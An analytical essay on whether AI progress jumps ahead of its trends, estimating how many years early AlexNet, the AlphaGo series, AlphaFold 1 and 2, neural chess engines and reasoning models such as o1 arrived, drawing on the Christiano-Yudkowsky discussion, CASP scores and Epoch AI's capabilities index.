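People who expect jumps often describe 2012 as a sudden break. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a blog post with charts of the results, notes that only one or two entries that year used deep learning (networks with many layers), and that these were far above the ceiling implied by the older techniques. This fairly describes the switch in methods. Russakovsky and colleagues likewise call 2012 a "turning point", but the numbers also fit the caption to their chart of winning scores, which describes "a steady reduction of error every year".

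The 2012 drop is weak evidence for a single huge leap, since on the best available reading AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. It is better evidence that a new method can multiply the rate of progress even when earlier winning scores showed no sign of it. A forecaster who extended the log trend from 2011 would have predicted an error of about 18% for 2015, five times the real figure.

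People who expect smooth progress can correctly point out that AlexNet falls short of the ten-year cut-off, but this doesn't mean the old trend was a good guide. They can also say, with some justice, that the measure was neglected, since 21 teams in three years is not many. Their better argument is that forecasters had some warning of the later progress. A forecaster who saw the 2012 result and assumed that the error would keep falling by the same proportion each year would have predicted 4.2% for 2015, close to the actual figure. That would have been a gamble in 2012, but by the end of 2013 there had been two fast years, and the error was still more than twice that of the better practised human.

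## How far ahead of its trend computer Go moved in 2016 and 2017

Computer Go is a better test case than ImageNet, because programs had been improving for about three decades before neural networks took over. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. By October 2017, its successor AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 3,000 Elo points above the strongest commercial programs of 2015. Christiano, who generally expects AI progress to be smooth, thinks this was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. The published ratings support roughly that figure. But the gain came in four steps, and DeepMind put far more people and computing power into the problem than anyone had before.

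### From random games to neural networks

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. There are about 250 legal moves at a typical turn and about 150 turns in a game, so no program can examine every continuation. Chess programs can't examine every continuation either, so they look some moves ahead and then score the position with a formula. Silver, Huang and colleagues explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) that researchers believed Go was too complex for this method to work.

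Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, offered another way to judge a position. The program plays many fast, partly random games, called rollouts, from that position to the end and counts how often each side wins. In each round, the program starts from the current position and follows moves that have done well so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it plays a rollout from there and uses the result to update the win rate of every move along the way. After thousands of rounds, it plays the move it has tried most often. The best programs, which played like strong amateurs, also used simple patterns learned from human games to pick out likely moves, so they weren't purely hand-built.

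AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can focus on a few promising moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games on KGS, an internet Go server, and it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to rely on rollouts alone. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game the program played against itself.

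Silver and colleagues measured what each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing it. On a single machine, the full program was rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,077 without the policy network and 1,457 without either. Crazy Stone, the strongest commercial program in their tournament, was rated 1,929. AlphaGo without its networks was weaker than Crazy Stone partly because its rollouts had less Go knowledge built into them. So the networks added about 1,400 points to AlphaGo but put it only about 960 points ahead of Crazy Stone.

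AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the rollouts and the hand-designed descriptions of the position, and merged the two networks into one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes how the network starts with random settings and learns by playing against itself, using tree search to choose its moves. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. The program still had the rules of Go and the symmetries of the board built in. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

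But most of the gain in strength came from changes other than learning without human games. In January 2017, a version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It had the same network design and training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-designed features. Master was rated 1,119 points above the version that beat Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was rated only 327 points above Master.

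### One stone a year

Go players measure strength in ranks, which run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upward. Professionals have a separate dan scale. Among amateurs, a difference of one rank equals about one handicap stone, a free move for the weaker player at the start of the game.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Grace estimates that faster hardware accounted for around half of this, since doubling a program's computing power added about 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels. Her best data come from the Go server KGS, where one version of the program Zen rose by nearly one dan a year between 2009 and 2013. The data from before programs played there are poor.

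An older series comes from the Ing Cup, a contest that ran until 2000, in which the winning program played strong young players who gave it a handicap. Progress averaged slightly less than a stone a year but was uneven. The handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point stayed the same for three years. Gaining four stones in one year put programs three years ahead of a trend of one stone a year, so computer Go had had a lead of that size before.

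Matches against humans provide a rough check on Grace's rate of one stone a year. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts the leading program of 1997 at about 6 kyu, because it won two of three games against strong young players who each gave it 11 stones. By 2015, Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan on KGS, a gain of 11 ranks in 18 years, or about 0.6 a year. The two figures come from different rating systems, whose ranks can differ considerably, but they give no reason to think that Grace's rate is too low.

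Computer Go had also begun to improve faster shortly before AlphaGo's first professional match became public. Brundage notes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (March 2016) that the highest rank achieved on KGS had been rising more slowly in recent years. Then programmers began adding neural networks. Facebook's program darkforest gained two or three dan in a few months and reached a solid 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly also because of neural networks. Neural networks were thus already improving several programs, of which AlphaGo was the strongest, so some of its lead over the old trend would probably have appeared without DeepMind.

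### Christiano's calculation

Christiano worked out his estimate in a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, published as a transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He took the earlier rate of progress to be about 200 Elo points a year and put DeepMind's 2017 system about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five years:

3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years early

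Christiano calls the 2017 system AlphaZero, but the paper he links to is about AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero was a later program, which *truth from zero* (2017) describes as a generalisation of AlphaGo Zero that also played chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

The ratings in that paper are close to the ones he uses, but the starting date seems to be wrong. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185. The program about 3,200 points below it was Crazy Stone, at 1,929, and the 2016 paper shows that this was the 2015 version. The gap is then 3,256 points in about two years:

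3,256 / 200 − 2 = 14 years early

The calculation can also start in 2012, as Christiano intended. He puts that year's programs at 4 or 5 dan, one or two ranks below the 2015 Crazy Stone. DeepMind treats one rank as roughly 230 points. Adding one or two ranks to the gap and subtracting five years gives a lead of 12 to 14 years, so his initial figure of 11 was probably a little low.

Christiano then subtracted at least two years because the newer program used more computing power during play. He also took something off because ratings based on a program's games against related programs tend to exaggerate differences at the top. This left seven to nine years, but he later added that his best guess, all things considered, was probably ten. He doesn't show how he reached ten, though he says he had understated how much of the gap lay below Lee's level. Earlier in the conversation he had suggested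 six years and then five.

The second deduction is harder to estimate. Two versions of a program tend to share weaknesses, so a newer version that has learned to exploit them can beat the older one more often than it would beat an unrelated player of the same strength. DeepMind tried to correct for this by including AlphaGo's games against Lee and the European champion Fan Hui when it calculated the ratings. Silver and colleagues say in the AlphaGo Zero paper that the ratings would otherwise be unrealistically high. But these games only help to set the ratings of the 2015 and 2016 versions. The next 1,446 points, up to AlphaGo Zero, are based largely on games between versions of AlphaGo. If that gain is a quarter too large, the lead shrinks by nearly two years. Subtracting both deductions from the lead of 12 to 14 years leaves about 8 to 10, so Christiano's guess of ten is plausible but at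 the upper end.

The lead built up over several programs. The table applies the same rate of 200 points a year to each new version, before any deductions. DeepMind named the first two versions after the players they beat.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Gain | Years of progress | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | – | – | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 6.1 | 5 to 6 |
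| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

No single step reaches AI Impacts' cut-off of ten years. With ratings for only 2015 and 2017, the same progress would count as a moderate discontinuity, but all five ratings show several smaller jumps close together. Image recognition followed a similar pattern after 2012, but Go moved ahead of its trend faster, gaining over ten years in two years, while image recognition gained 18 years in four.

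### The dispute over stones and Elo

Christiano gave his first estimates in stones. Yudkowsky objected that Elo was the obvious measure, and that someone looking back could always search for a different measure on which progress seemed predictable. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He also thought that going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan was an enormous leap for four years.

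Christiano replied that the graph was not made in hindsight, since it dated from 2014. Grace's report is actually from December 2013, which helps his case slightly. He also explained that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, the difference corresponding to one stone among amateurs. Yudkowsky accepted this.

The reply answers the charge of hindsight, but Yudkowsky was right that the unit matters. On the computer-go.info graph, each professional grade is worth only a third of a stone, so the top professional rank is level with amateur 9 dan. A 6-dan program in 2015 was therefore three stones below the best humans, or about three years behind at the old rate. *truth from zero* puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 Elo points above the best humans, which places them at a little under 3,700. That is about 1,700 points above Crazy Stone, a gap that would have taken more than eight years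 to close at the old rate. Someone who counted handicap stones would have found AlphaGo's victories much less surprising than someone who counted Elo points.

Christiano's final calculation is in Elo, so it avoids most of this problem. It still depends on converting the old trend from stones to Elo, and he says he doesn't entirely believe DeepMind's conversion. The handicap games in DeepMind's 2016 tournament provide another way to estimate the value of a stone. A four-stone handicap, worth three free moves under the rules DeepMind used, raised the ratings of Crazy Stone, Zen and a third program, Pachi, by 597, 525 and 458 points, or about 150 to 200 points per stone. Before deductions, AlphaGo Zero was about 20 years early if the old trend was 150 points a year, and 12 years early if it was 230. An error in the conversion is therefore more likely to have made the jump look too small than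 too large.

### Hardware, effort and method

Brundage, writing the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee began, argues that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before judging how big an advance AlphaGo was. The largest version DeepMind tested ran on 1,920 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 280 GPUs (graphics processors), far more than any previously reported Go program. Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs and no GPUs. The smallest version of AlphaGo used 48 CPUs and one GPU, and its rating of about 2,200 was only slightly above those of Crazy Stone and Zen. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people, while individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most of the earlier programs. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of schedule, but that it isn't obvious whether it departed from a trend properly adjusted for these inputs.

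His comparison of the smallest version with its rivals is a little unfair to that version, which had two seconds per move while the rivals had five. Grace's figures also suggest that hardware can't explain the whole gain. Going from Crazy Stone's 32 CPUs to the 1,202 that AlphaGo used in DeepMind's tournament is a little over five doublings. At 100 points per doubling, that would have raised Crazy Stone to about 2,450. This is probably an overestimate, since each doubling tends to add less than the one before. AlphaGo's rating on that hardware was 3,140, which leaves nearly 700 points unexplained, or about three and a half years of progress at the old rate.

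The later versions fit Brundage's argument less well. AlphaGo Lee needed 48 of Google's specialised neural-network chips during play, while Master and AlphaGo Zero were far stronger with four each. The AlphaGo Zero paper attributes much of this improvement to network design. In tests that held the training data fixed, using a residual network improved AlphaGo by over 600 rating points, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. The residual design came from image recognition, where it had won the ImageNet contest in 2015. These gains may be overstated because the ratings come from games between closely related versions of the program, but together they would cover the whole gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master.

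Training still took a great deal of computing power. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three-day run, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 150 moves, that is more than nine years of playing time, which DeepMind fitted into three days by running many games at once. Christiano's two-year deduction applies only to hardware used during play, not to training.

The 3,256 points break down roughly into five gains. Single-machine AlphaGo was about 960 points ahead of Crazy Stone, mostly because of its networks, and running it on many machines added about 250. AlphaGo Lee gained about 600 from larger networks, more training, better training data and faster chips. The redesign that produced Master added about 1,100, and AlphaGo Zero added about 330 more. If the 960-point and 1,100-point gains count as new methods, then new methods account for almost two-thirds of the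 total. That share is an upper estimate, because the new methods also needed GPUs and heavy training. The hardware used during play accounts for perhaps two years of the lead.

The effects of better methods and faster hardware are hard to separate because each made the other more useful. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors did little to improve Go programs, which couldn't make good use of them. Tree search with rollouts let programs benefit from faster processors, and neural networks then gave programmers a reason to use GPUs. Effort can't be counted separately either, because it went into buying the hardware and finding the methods.

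### Whether a jump bought with more inputs counts

AI Impacts' definition counts the jump whatever its cause, because it only compares a score with its own past. That makes sense for anyone who wants to know how soon a capability will arrive. Knowing that a superhuman Go program had taken a lot of chips would not have better prepared the people who had to deal with it in 2017. But someone who wants to know whether a single new idea can produce a sudden leap needs to adjust for inputs first. After that adjustment, AlphaGo's 2015 version looks only a few years ahead of the trend.

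A jump that comes from extra spending also fits Christiano's explanation that computer Go was neglected, because DeepMind could multiply the earlier effort many times over. The step from AlphaGo Lee to Master is harder to explain this way, because a team that was already large and well funded made it within ten months. But Christiano could fairly answer that he expects progress to be smooth when many teams compete, and this was only one team.

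A jump can also be larger if a project starts later, when more inputs such as hardware are available. Brundage points out that hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. He suggests that if the same project had started 10 or 20 years later, cheaper hardware might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman in one jump.

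## Protein structure, chess, speech and translation compared

Many biologists and drug designers wanted a computer that could predict the shapes of proteins, whereas few people needed one that plays Go well. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take years, but reading the order of the amino acids is quick and cheap. Researchers had tried for about half a century to predict the shape from the order before DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 managed it for most single proteins in 2020.

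### The CASP contest and its score

Since 1994, teams have tested their methods every two years at CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures are still unpublished, and the teams send back predictions. As Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) explain in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the teams can't see the measured structures, and the independent assessors don't know who made each prediction. The hardest category, free modelling, contains proteins with no detectable relative among the known structures, so teams can't start from a relative's shape.

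The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to assess the 2020 contest, describe it in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids that land within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

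GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If 20% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 45% within 2, 75% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 60. A random structure gets about 20. A score of 50 roughly means that the overall fold is right, and as scores rise above 80, more of the details are right too. Predictions that score above about 90 are competitive with laboratory measurement.

### How early AlphaFold was in 2018

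CASP scores improved quickly from a very low start in the early contests, then barely moved for years. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), a blog post by a researcher who competed that year, plots the best team's average score on the hardest proteins. The curve is roughly flat for the ten years before 2012, rises slightly in 2014 and climbs steeply in 2016.

DeepMind entered for the first time in 2018 and won with a program named AlphaFold. AlQuraishi calculates that it gained about 1.8 times as much as the average contest between 2012 and 2016. Contests are two years apart, so this is 3.6 years of progress in two:

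1.8 × 2 − 2 = 1.6 years early

The runner-up made almost exactly the expected gain. AlQuraishi adds that the gain from 2014 to 2016 was about as large as AlphaFold's but made few if any headlines. On this reading, AlphaFold roughly doubled the pace of an acceleration that academic groups had already started. Lupas and colleagues likewise call AlphaFold's performance "more incremental than transformational", because it gave the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins.

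But the result depends on starting the trend in 2012. The field made two average contests' worth of progress from 2012 to 2016 and almost none in the decade before, which comes to two contests' worth in 14 years:

1.8 / (2/14) − 2 = 10.6 years early

That is enough for a moderate discontinuity. The 2016 advance counts as a much larger one. If it was also worth 1.8 contests of progress, only 0.2 contests' worth remains for the previous 12 years, and the formula puts the advance 106 years early. This mostly shows that the measure is unreliable after a plateau, when the past rate it divides by is close to zero.

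By convention, AI Impacts accepts a faster trend only after two jumps in a row, which would favour the longer history. The shorter history still seems a better guide to what people could have expected in 2018, because they knew why the scores had started to rise and several groups were already trying deep learning.

### How early AlphaFold 2 was in 2020

The table uses the winning team's median score on the hardest proteins. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives scores of around 40 for 2016 and just under 60 for 2018, and DeepMind (2020) reports 87.0 for AlphaFold 2.

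| Year | Winner | Median GDT, hardest proteins | Gain | Years early, 2012–2016 trend | Years early, 2002–2016 trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Academic group | about 40 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | AlphaFold | 59 | 19 | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 87 | 28 | 3.3 | 16.6 |

If AlphaFold's 19-point gain was equal to 1.8 contests of progress, and contests are two years apart, the recent rate was about 5.3 points a year. At that rate, AlphaFold 2's 28-point gain would have taken 5.3 years instead of two, so it came about 3.3 years early. This conversion is rough because AlQuraishi used averages and these scores are medians. It probably overstates the old rate, since it implies that the best team in 2012 scored about 19, no better than chance. If that team's median was really 30, the rate was 2.5 points a year and AlphaFold 2 was about nine years early.

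AlphaFold 2's rivals provide another estimate. The next best team in 2020 scored 62, about 25 points behind AlphaFold 2 and 22 points above the 2016 winner. At that pace of 5.5 points a year, the rest of the field would have needed another four and a half years to catch up. DeepMind contributed even to this pace, because it had explained its 2018 method well enough for many groups to reproduce the results.

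AlQuraishi recalls in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that in 2018 he hadn't expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2's median score across all the proteins, easy and hard, was 92.4. His forecast was therefore about eight years too late, although that measures his surprise and not a break in the trend.

Measuring the gains in points also understates the second step, because there was less left to gain. AlphaFold cut the gap between the winning score and a perfect 100 from 60 points to 41, or by about a third. AlphaFold 2 then cut it to 13, or by two-thirds.

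An unusually easy set of proteins can't explain this. Each contest uses different proteins, and *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* notes that this adds random noise to comparisons between contests. But the organisers found almost no change in the difficulty of the hardest category up to 2018, and AlQuraishi reports that they judged the 2020 set harder than the previous few. AlphaFold 2 also had the best prediction for 88 of 97 proteins.

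The higher scores also made a practical difference. Lupas and colleagues had tried for almost a decade to work out the structure of one membrane protein from their laboratory data, and they solved it readily with AlphaFold 2's prediction, which scored about 80. The next best predictions, which scored about 55, had the overall fold right but were poor starting points for interpreting the data.

### A second learned method made the larger jump

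Many methods before AlphaFold relied on evolutionary evidence. If two positions in a protein tend to mutate together across related proteins, they probably touch in the folded shape, and a reliable list of such contacts narrows the possible structures. For years, only about 20% of the most confident predicted contacts were correct. One difficulty was that if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to mutate together, even if they don't touch.

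Statistical models that considered all the pairs at once dealt with this problem. According to the CASP organisers' website, they helped to raise the best precision from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016. Deep networks then raised it to 70% in 2018 by treating the table of contacts as an image. AlphaFold went further and predicted a range of likely distances for each pair of amino acids. It used these to score how well a structure fit the predictions, then adjusted the structure step by step to improve the score.

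AlQuraishi thinks other groups would probably have reached similar results by 2020. One group had also learned to predict distances, another had better software for turning contacts into a structure, and they were working separately and largely in secret.

AlphaFold 2 was a new design. Its developers trained the whole system together, from sequence to final structure, and let the network return repeatedly to the sequences of related proteins instead of working from a summary of them. Predicted structures improved most in 2020, but contact prediction hardly improved that year. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* gives the best contact precision as 74.4% in 2018 and 75.1% in 2020, so someone who followed only that measure would have seen a plateau.

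Learned methods had therefore already taken the lead by 2018, before the largest jump, which came when one learned method replaced another. For this reason, AlQuraishi rejects the description of AlphaFold 2 as proteins' "ImageNet moment". He thinks the closest thing to one was a 2016 paper by Jinbo Xu's group, the first to show deep learning having a real effect on the problem. Similarly, in Go, the redesign that produced AlphaGo Master added nearly as much playing strength as the first AlphaGo had.

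Progress on single proteins then slowed, probably because there was little left to improve. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* found a small gain in 2022 and almost none in 2024. Predictions for complexes of several proteins still had room to improve, and by one measure their accuracy almost doubled in 2022.

### Chess stayed close to its trend

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by having them play one another at tournament speed on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* assumes a linear trend in the Elo rating of the best program on the association's list, and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress on that trend between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump it reports, in 2008, equaled about four years of progress.

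In 2008, a new version of the conventional chess program Rybka took the lead just as the Swedish association began testing some programs on a much faster computer. Both seem to have contributed to that year's jump in ratings, which had nothing to do with learning. Rating lists that hadn't changed their hardware also jumped at around that time, so the faster computer probably wasn't the only cause. But the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, which a new version of one program is unlikely to explain.

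Neural chess programs judge positions with a network that has learned from games, instead of the usual scoring formula that programmers have adjusted over many years. An early one, Giraffe, had a rating of only 2,412 in 2015, which the srconstantin blog's survey of AI performance compares to the engines of the late 1990s.

DeepMind's AlphaZero did much better two years later. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates its rating at just below 3,500, based on a small chart with unclear labels. The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,529 in 2019, or about 48 points a year. That trend gives a rating of about 3,430 for 2017, so AlphaZero was perhaps a year ahead. This lead is too small to rely on because the ratings come from different sets of opponents. The list's top rating reached 3,558 by July 2020. Stockfish, the leading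 conventional program, adopted a neural evaluation later that year, so these ratings don't include its effect.

The new method may not have caused a sudden jump in chess because the old one was already so good. Programmers had been improving chess engines for half a century, and a new program sets a record only when it beats the best existing one. Learning like Giraffe's could therefore improve for years without affecting the record. In Go, the existing programs were still at amateur level, so a new method could pass them while it still had plenty of room to improve.

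Testing on standard computers prevents newcomers from getting a higher rating by using more processors, but it also excludes programs that need special chips, as AlphaZero did. The smooth curve is therefore good evidence about chess software on ordinary computers, but weaker evidence about the best chess possible on any hardware.

### Speech recognition and translation

In speech recognition, srconstantin's charts show accuracy on conversations levelling off before a discontinuity in 2011, when researchers combined deep networks with the older statistical models. The survey gives no figure in years for either the plateau or the drop in errors. By 2016, Microsoft had reduced the word error rate on a standard set of telephone conversations to 6.3%.

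BLEU scores a machine translation by counting the words and phrases it shares with a human translation. The best Chinese-to-English BLEU score rose only from 0.30 to 0.32 between 2008 and 2012. Google's 2016 neural system scored in the same range as older systems, at 0.404 into French and 0.263 into German, but people rated its translations 60% to 87% better.

### What the larger jumps have in common

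The table lists each step separately, with the rate of progress that followed it. The Go figure is for the first AlphaGo, before any deduction for hardware. After deductions, the full lead by 2017 was about 8 to 10 years. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Step | Metric | Years early | Prior effort | Change in computing power | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 2012 | Top-5 error | 3 to 6 | 21 teams in three years | Move to two graphics processors | Nearly six times the old rate, on a log scale |
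| Go, 2015 | Elo | 5 to 6 | Mostly individuals and small groups | From 32 processors to over 1,000 | About five times the old rate until 2017 |
| Proteins, 2018 | GDT | 1.6 (11 on the longer trend) | About 100 groups, many academic | – | Faster still in 2020 |
| Proteins, 2020 | GDT | 3 to 9 (17 on the longer trend) | As in 2018, plus DeepMind | Equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks | Close to zero, near the ceiling |
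| Chess, 2008 (no learning) | Elo | 4 | Half a century of work | Faster test computer | Regular, about 48 points a year |
| Chess, 2017 | Elo | About 1 | Half a century of work | Specialised chips | Regular up to 2020 |
| Speech, 2011 | Word error | – | – | – | Continued improvement |
| Translation, 2016 | BLEU | No visible jump | – | – | – |

Little prior effort in a field is the most promising predictor of a large jump. Image recognition and Go had few serious competitors and moved well ahead of their trends, while chess had many and its learned programs barely beat its trend. This fits Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo.

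Protein structure is hard to fit to this explanation because it was a famous problem with an established contest, which 98 research groups entered in 2018. But most of the groups were small. AlQuraishi estimated the number of academic researchers in the low hundreds. He also criticised the big drug companies for letting an outsider beat them on a problem that mattered more to them than to DeepMind's parent company. By that standard, the effort was small relative to the value of the answer.

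That doesn't fully explain the 2020 jump. By then the field had had two years to respond to the first AlphaFold, and Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report in their paper on that year's contest that other groups had overtaken it. AlphaFold 2 still made the larger jump. Christiano's supporters could answer, as with AlphaGo Master, that there was still only one well-funded team. But it's easy to call a field neglected after someone has outperformed everyone else in it. A fair test would measure spending before the jump, in the same way for every field.

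Some of the jumps, most clearly the one in Go, coincided with a sudden increase in resources, but it's hard to separate this from the effect of little earlier work on the problem. Large jumps also seem to follow plateaus, though partly because jumps are measured against the past rate of progress, so a slow rate makes them look larger. Plentiful data doesn't distinguish the cases well. Proteins had about 170,000 known structures to learn from and ImageNet had over a million photographs, but chess hardly jumped, even though a chess program can generate as many games as it needs.

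Eight steps in six fields are too few to settle which feature matters, especially as only six of the steps have an estimate in years. The two protein steps aren't independent, and DeepMind was responsible for four of the eight. People also know about most of these cases because something dramatic happened. srconstantin's survey found that, as of 2016, learned methods had arrived in several language tasks without much effect. Neural networks were first used on one question-answering test in 2014 and were not a discontinuous advance on the best models of 2013, and the best program at recognising paraphrases didn't use deep learning.

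## Whether reasoning models broke the trend of language models

Many large companies were racing to improve language models when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. It was the first model to write out long chains of reasoning without a user asking for them. People who expect smooth progress can attribute the jumps in Go and protein structure to there being only one well-funded team working on each, but they can't explain a jump in language models that way. If a new method can cause a jump in a crowded and expensive field, we should see it in the scores from that autumn.

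### A new method in a crowded field

An ordinary language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in a large body of text, and its developers then train it to follow instructions. A reasoning model also goes through a long stage of reinforcement learning. Its developers give it problems, often in mathematics or programming, and a program checks its answers. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. It also writes out its reasoning when people use it, so a hard question can take far more computing power than it would with an ordinary model.

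The extra training for reasoning can take little computation compared with the training before it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as its ordinary model V3. Estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, imply that R1 took only about 18% more computation in total than V3.

OpenAI's rivals were close behind it in developing reasoning models. R1 came out four months after o1-preview and scored higher on Epoch AI's main measure of capability. Google and Anthropic also had reasoning models by February 2025. According to Epoch AI, the full version of o1, released in December 2024, led its capability measure for a little over three months, while GPT-4 had led for roughly a year. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may have been neglected before 2024, but developers were already trying to raise the scores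 it improved.

### How Epoch builds its index

Language models improve so fast that a single benchmark soon stops being useful, because the best models all get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In its simplest form, the model is

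expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. This is much like the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model rated 130 should score 27% on it, a model rated 140 should score 50%, and a model rated 150 should score 73%.

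Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the full set of results, because none is known in advance. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is. This overlap lets Epoch compare GPT-4 with models from 2026, even though few single tests could usefully compare them. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other scores can shift slightly between editions. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives the scores better-justified margins of error.

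The index is far broader than a Go rating, but its results still depend on the choice of tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 and scored 170 on the mathematics tests. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

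### How early o1 was

GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, a rise of about 3.3 points a year. In the edition of the scores that Epoch used to study GPT-4's long lead, o1-preview has 135.9 and its smaller sibling o1-mini has 136.6. Both came out in September 2024, 0.23 years after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AI Impacts' formula gives:

o1-preview: 5.9 / 3.3 − 0.23 = 1.6 years early

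o1-mini: 6.6 / 3.3 − 0.23 = 1.8 years early

But Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not have held the record. In the edition Epoch used to study the speed-up, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already scored 132.3 in May 2024. Using that score makes the earlier trend steeper and the step to o1 smaller. The table also includes a version that uses the rate Epoch fitted to the whole period from December 2021 to April 2024.

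| Previous record | Earlier rate (points a year) | o1-preview, years early | o1-mini, years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.3 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.3 | 8.3 (fitted) | Under 0.1 | 0.2 |

The lower rows are probably fairer. The rate of 3.3 points a year is measured from GPT-4, which was 7 points better than GPT-3.5 had been a year earlier. Hardly any model beat GPT-4 in the following twelve months, and starting from a plateau exaggerates the lead, as it did with protein structure.

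The full o1 was a bigger step, scoring 142.3. If the whole gain from Gemini 1.5 Pro to the full o1 counts as one advance, it came about 1.3 years early at the 5.5-point rate, which is still a small jump compared with the one in Go in 2015.

Ordinary models could also make steps of this size. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a non-reasoning model, scored 4.0 points more than GPT-4o had eleven days before, and o1-mini then beat Gemini by 4.1. By the same formula, with GPT-4 to GPT-4o as the earlier trend, Gemini 1.5 Pro was 1.8 years early. But the scores are not precise enough to rely on much for comparisons this fine. Epoch's interval is 125 to 134 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 131 to 138 for o1-mini, so even the order of the two models is a little uncertain.

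### The faster rate after 2024

The trend after o1 is much clearer. The record rose by about 15 points a year from o1-mini's 136.4 to Gemini 3 Pro's 154.0 in November 2025. It rose at about the same rate from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If o1 had been a one-off jump, the index would have climbed by 8 points a year or less afterward.

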